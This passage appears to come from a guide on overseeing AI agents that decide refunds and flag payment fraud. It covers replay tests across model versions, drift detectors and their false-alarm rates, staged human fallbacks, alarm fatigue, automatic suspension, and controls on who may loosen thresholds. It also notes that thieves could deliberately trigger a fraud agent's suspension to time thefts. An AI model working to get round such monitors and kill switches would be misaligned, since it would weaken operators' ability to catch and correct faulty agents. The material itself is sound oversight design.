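| Llama 3 to 3.1 (Cacioli) | 1.6 points more accurate | 21% of questions reliably changed |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 (Cacioli) | 2.8 points more accurate | 28% of questions reliably changed |
| Five pairs of essay graders (Sunkavalli) | Up to 133 points out of 1,000 | Not the focus of the test |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (Zhang and Yang) | More lenient | 59% of the top 30% changed |

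None of these studies tested refund or fraud decisions, and several used small models. But *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) also found differences between versions when it used scientific papers to test twenty models released between February and November 2026. It recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for every new version. This advice would apply to a fraud agent that blocks payments at risk level 4, since a new model may use the levels differently.

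Edits to the agent's instructions can have the same effect. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks successive revisions of a prompt and notes that newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, leaving average accuracy nearly unchanged.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several signs that might predict which cases an update will break, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. The best sign depended on the task and the pair of models. Measuring the signs required access to the models' internals, so a company that rents its model has to rely on replay.

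Detecting a large change doesn't take many stored cases. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to catch four of the five changes in strictness, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Yes/no decisions contain less information than scores, so a refund agent needs more cases.

#### Moving to a new version

If the supplier lets the company stay on a particular version, the company can replay the stored cases on a new version before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests grouping the cases by risk, running each several times and deciding beforehand how much breakage is acceptable in each group. For example, the company might accept 15 changed decisions on refunds under $20 but only two on refunds over $80. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends rerunning the tests after any change to the prompt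 or a major update to the documents the agent consults.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) has a stricter rule. When the supplier releases a new version, the company suspends the agent, discards its baseline and lets it resume only after it has passed validation and has a new baseline. This makes sense if the supplier replaces the old version automatically. A company that can keep the old version running doesn't need to suspend the agent, and can collect the new baseline by running the new version on live cases without carrying out its decisions.

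The old version won't be available forever. According to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. Sunkavalli lost access to one model partway through the study when its provider restricted it as outdated. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version, so the company should check that it uses one that does.

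## Testing the alarms and responding to them

A new version of an agent needs a new baseline, and the company should test the new thresholds before relying on them. The test has to measure the false-alarm interval, the detection delay and the share of faults the alarms miss.

### Replaying past months and adding faults

The company first tests the thresholds on data from past months, in chronological order, leaving out days with a known fault. Each alarm is then either false or a sign of something nobody noticed at the time, so someone should investigate it.

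A few months of data reveal little about rare false alarms. The simplified CUSUM rule for audited refunds should give a false alarm about every 410 days, so six quiet months will probably contain none. But a much worse rule that averages one false alarm every 60 days would also have none in six months about 5% of the time. Singh's tests had the same weakness, since five runs of 30 quiet days total only 150 days.

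For a longer test, the company can pick two-week stretches of its history at random and join them into an artificial record of several thousand days. This keeps most of the tendency for one bad day to follow another. But the artificial record can't include a day worse than the worst real one, so the rule will look slightly better than it is.

Next, the company adds faults of known size. To test the band on approvals, software turns 28 randomly chosen refusals a day into approvals. To test the audit rule, it adds the errors that auditors would have found. It repeats each fault from about 100 different starting dates, because the delay depends partly on where the running sum happens to be. Singh's changes all built up over ten days, but a company should also try sudden faults and slower ones. If errors follow a Poisson distribution, the results for the audit rule would be roughly these:

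| Wrong approvals per 100 | Average delay | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from 2 to 3 | 19 days | $11,000 |
| Jump from 2 to 4 | 6 days | $7,000 |
| Jump from 2 to 6 | 3 days | $6,000 |
| Climb from 2 to 4 over 30 days | 3 weeks | $10,000 |

The smallest fault costs the most because it goes unnoticed for so long. If it lasted only a week, the rule would usually miss it.

### What counts as a true alarm

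Iovine and colleagues propose definitions for scoring such tests. The first alarm within a set window after a change begins is true. Later alarms in the same window are repeats, which don't count against the detector, and alarms outside every window are false. Suppose the company adds a fault on 1 March and sets a 20-day window. An alarm on 8 March is true, another on 12 March is a repeat, and one on 2 April is false.

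A longer test window makes it more likely that a false alarm will be mistaken for a detection. With 20 measures on bands of three standard errors, a false alarm sounds about every 19 days, so a monitor that couldn't detect the added fault at all would still appear to catch it in about 65% of 20-day windows. The company can check for this by running the monitor on the same days without the added fault and counting how often an alarm sounds.

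Iovine and colleagues combine the results into one score:

score = share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / window)

The score makes it easy to rank detectors, but it is poor for choosing a threshold. The share of alarms that are false depends on how many changes the tester adds. About half the alarms from those 20 bands would be false with 19 changes a year, and about nine in ten with two. The score also leaves out the cost of a false alarm or a day's delay. The CUSUM cost formula includes both, so a company can use that formula instead, with its own measured intervals and delays.

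The benchmark's results show how much detectors differ. On one stream with gradual changes, three common ones monitored the errors of a simple statistical classifier:

| Detector | Changes missed | False-alarm interval | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 40% | 9,700 cases | 520 cases |
| CUSUM | 60% | 91,000 cases | 2,900 cases |
| DDM | 70% | 238,000 cases | 2,700 cases |

At 100 audits a day, ADWIN would give a false alarm about every three months and DDM about every six and a half years, but DDM would take almost four weeks to react to the changes it caught. Page–Hinkley was also slow and gave few false alarms across all 16 streams. Two other detectors, OPTWIN and one based on EWMA, missed so many changes that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. The default settings probably put some detectors at a disadvantage.

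### A graded response

An alarm is useful only if someone knows what to do next. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, advises organisations to prepare procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos sorts the IT requests its agent receives by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

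A refund company can use similar levels as fallbacks, and choose between them by cost. Having people decide all 2,000 requests a day, at $5 each, costs $10,000. Now suppose 30% of refunds are above $50 and average $75. Sending only those to people costs $2,100 a day and covers 56% of the money, so it pays for itself once extra wrong refunds cost more than about $3,750 a day. Full review becomes the better choice above about $18,000 a day. Each additional wrong approval in 100 audits represents about $560 a day, which gives these triggers:

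| Step | Trigger | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm or amber reading | Analyst on duty | Start the same day, report within two days |
| Lower the agent's limit to $50 a refund | 9 wrong approvals in 100 audits, or no explanation after two days | Refund manager | Four hours |
| Send every case to people | 34 wrong approvals in 100 audits | Head of customer service | One hour |
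| Suspend all payments | Hourly limit reached three hours running, or a payment that should be impossible, such as a second refund on one order | Payment software, which then calls the manager on duty | Immediately |

A doubling of errors, which costs $1,120 a day, justifies only an investigation at first. If the fault affects one kind of request, such as damaged goods, sending just those requests to human reviewers is cheaper than any step that applies to all requests.

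The company should restore the agent's powers in stages, starting with refunds under $50. Before each stage, someone should have found the cause, the corrected agent should have passed a replay of the stored cases, and an audit should show that the error rate is back to normal. One workable rule is to audit 750 approvals and continue if 20 or fewer are wrong. An agent still at a 4% error rate would pass about 3% of the time, while one back at 2% would pass about 92% of the time.

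While staff are deciding every case, the agent can keep making decisions that nobody carries out. It would approve about 1,400 requests a day, so staff could collect 750 comparisons in little more than half a day. They should decide before they see the agent's answer, because IMDA warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before.

### Why the safe default differs

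When the refund agent stops, the company can hold the money. Most customers lose only a day or two, and the company can still pay every one of them. A shopper at a checkout can't wait that long, so the company has to decide in advance what happens to payments if the fraud agent stops. With a loss of $100 per missed fraud and $4 per wrongful block, an ordinary day would cost:

| Who decides | Frauds let through | Honest customers blocked | Cost |
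|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, working normally | 40 | 998 | $8,000 |
| An older scoring model with 60% recall | 80 | 998 | $12,000 |
| Nobody, and every payment goes through | 200 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Nobody, and every payment fails | 0 | 99,800 | $399,000 |

Declining everything costs about 20 times as much as approving everything. It would be cheaper only if more than 3.8% of payments were fraudulent, or about 3,850 a day. Approving everything for more than a few hours is also dangerous, because thieves who noticed would send more payments. An older model is the best fallback here, and a company that has one should keep it running so it can take over within seconds.

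### When people can't keep up

People could also review the payments that the fraud agent flags. Reviewing 1,158 flags a day takes about 96 hours at five minutes each. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful review a day, the company needs 17 people, who can handle 1,224 flags. If fraud rises fivefold, the 1,790 daily flags take about 149 hours and need 25 people. A team of 17 would fall behind by 566 cases a day and have more than three days' work waiting after a week. A faulty update that produced the same number of flags would overwhelm them just as quickly, so human review can fail when it is needed.

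In NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), New York's financial regulator fined the payment company Block $40 million for failings that included a backlog of alerts about possible money laundering and other suspicious activity. The backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. Block hadn't foreseen how fast its Cash App service would generate alerts as it gained customers, and new monitoring tools added to the number. The regulator's review of 2021 and 2022 found that investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, and suspicious activity continued in the meantime.

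A company can plan for a surge by deciding which cases people will skip. On the day with 1,790 flags, 699 are at risk level 5, and about 86% of those are fraudulent. If the agent blocks all 699 without review, people have 1,091 level 4 payments to check, which takes 91 hours and is within the team's capacity. However, this also blocks about 99 honest customers a day. Hiring eight more reviewers would avoid that, but they would have little to do on ordinary days.

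### Alarm fatigue

People who see too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines this alarm fatigue by quantities a company can measure, including the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. It reports that overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or looking only at those marked severe.

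Hospitals and security teams receive far more alarms than a refund company would. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient a day, and cites studies in which over 80% needed no action. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security centre with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, came from real attacks.

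*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on what causes fatigue. It covers 112 primary-care clinicians who received almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders, such as those about vaccines and screening. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per appointment, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and new reminders didn't lose their effect over time. The study was observational, so something else about the clinicians who got more reminders might explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that a company should merge repeated alarms about one fault into a single case.

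*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which security staff saw false alarms as a smaller problem than having managers whose priorities differed from analysts'.

A refund company's drift alarms are too rare to overload anyone, but staff can still learn to assume they are false. The 20 bands give about 19 false alarms a year. If two real changes also occur, only two alarms in 21 are real, and the chance that any given ten in a row are all false is more than a third. Fraud reviewers are more like the nurses, since each sees dozens of cases a day and about six in seven are legitimate. Managers can test both groups by planting known faults and frauds and measuring how quickly and accurately staff respond.

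#### Raising the share of real alarms

Suppose each real change moves one of the 20 measures by two standard errors. The company could then choose among these options:

| Method | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of 3 standard errors | 19 | Just under 10% | 6 days |
| Bands of 3.8 standard errors | 1 | Two-thirds | 28 days |
| Bands of 3, with a second check before anyone gets an alarm | 2 | Half | 9 days |
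| CUSUMs instead of bands | 1 | Two-thirds | 5 days |

The second check might be a day of extra audits that confirms 80% of real changes and 10% of false alarms. Widening the bands is the easiest option, but it is by far the slowest to detect a fault. CUSUM looks best on every measure, but only if days are independent and the company has tuned it to the right size of change.

Teams can also rank alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored each security alert by its severity and by other recent alerts. The score rose, for example, if several different rules had triggered on the same computer or if that type of alert was rare. On average across eight data sets, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% with severity alone. They also collected reports from companies that use such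 scores, though they regard these as anecdotal. At one company, the share of alerts that were real reportedly rose from 7% to 33%.

Ranking suits the queue of fraud flags, where staff can work down from the top until their time runs out, though cases at the bottom may wait indefinitely. For drift alarms, the company could prioritize weeks when appeals and audited errors both rise. Two measures based on the same data, such as approvals and total refunds, shouldn't count as separate evidence.

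### Should suspension be automatic?

Software can stop an agent in seconds, even at night, without waiting for a meeting. A manager might hesitate because stopping the agent delays thousands of refunds and the alarm could be false. If the refund agent is overpaying by $19,000 a day and staff would need two days to find the cause and stop it, an automatic stop saves $38,000.

But each stop costs $10,000 a day in human review. If a false alarm stops the agent for one day and a real failure stops it for two, a real stop saves a net $18,000 and a false one wastes $10,000. Automatic suspension therefore pays only if more than about 36% of stops are real. Just under 10% of drift alarms are real, so stopping the agent for each one would lose money. Most of the faults they find are also smaller ones, for which a stop costs more than it saves. Aldridge and Krawciw likewise have their drift alarm start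 a review rather than stop the model. Automatic suspension is better suited to a second refund on the same order. This should never happen, so almost every such alarm will be real.

Abusers could also cause a suspension on purpose. Someone who got the refund agent suspended by flooding it with claims might only annoy honest customers, but thieves who could get the fraud agent suspended would time it to suit their thefts. An alarm on the fraud agent should therefore automatically switch to the older model and require one-time codes for doubtful payments.

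The switch that stops refunds has to work whether a person or a program decides to use it. Since refunds go through a separate program that checks the limits, staff can stop them all there without changing the agent. A drill every few months would show how long this takes and whether it also stops payments already in the queue. The measured time would replace the guess in the loss-budget formula.

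### Who may change a threshold

Anyone on duty should be able to lower a payment limit immediately, because the worst result is that some refunds are held. Raising a limit should require approval from two people, including one from outside the team that runs the agent. Moving the fraud agent's cut-off is risky in either direction, so every change to it should require the same two-person approval.

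The record of each change should include the old and new values, who requested and approved it, the reason, and its expiry date. It should also give the false-alarm interval, delay and worst loss before and after the change. Regulators may ask for this reasoning. Block's system raised an alert about a bitcoin transfer only when more than 1% of the recipient wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the transfer automatically only above 10%. NYDFS objected that any such transfer is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to support a threshold above zero.

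Aldridge and Krawciw also want the ratio between the costs of a wrongful block and a missed fraud to be written down, independently approved, and given its own version history. If someone cut the assumed cost of a wrongful block from $4 to $2, the best cut-off would fall from 3.8% to 2.0% and the agent would block more customers. With a separate history, a reviewer would see this as a policy change rather than part of a routine model update.

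#### Limits that only ever loosen

Small increases to a limit add up. If a manager raises the $75,000 daily limit by 5% after each of four breaches, the limit reaches about $91,000, and the worst loss over nine days grows from $171,000 to about $316,000.

Dhananjeyan and U found this pattern in a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule gives too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops it from flagging certain cases. Over nine years they added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. The figures come from an automated method, and one author agreed with about 83% of the added exclusions it identified. They describe published rules rather than any company's system.

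Dhananjeyan and U's suggested explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion removes the alarm that would prompt that review. The same explanation would apply to refund limits. They recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. They also found that 31% of the additions only lengthened an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would miss. A company using a refund agent should therefore log additions to any list of exempt customers or products, as well as changes to the limits.

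To find limits that have been gradually raised, someone outside the team can list every change made within two weeks of an alarm and count how many loosened the threshold. That person can also apply the original thresholds to the past year's data. If the original daily limit would have stopped payments on 30 days and the current one stopped them on none, the team should be able to explain each of those 30 days.
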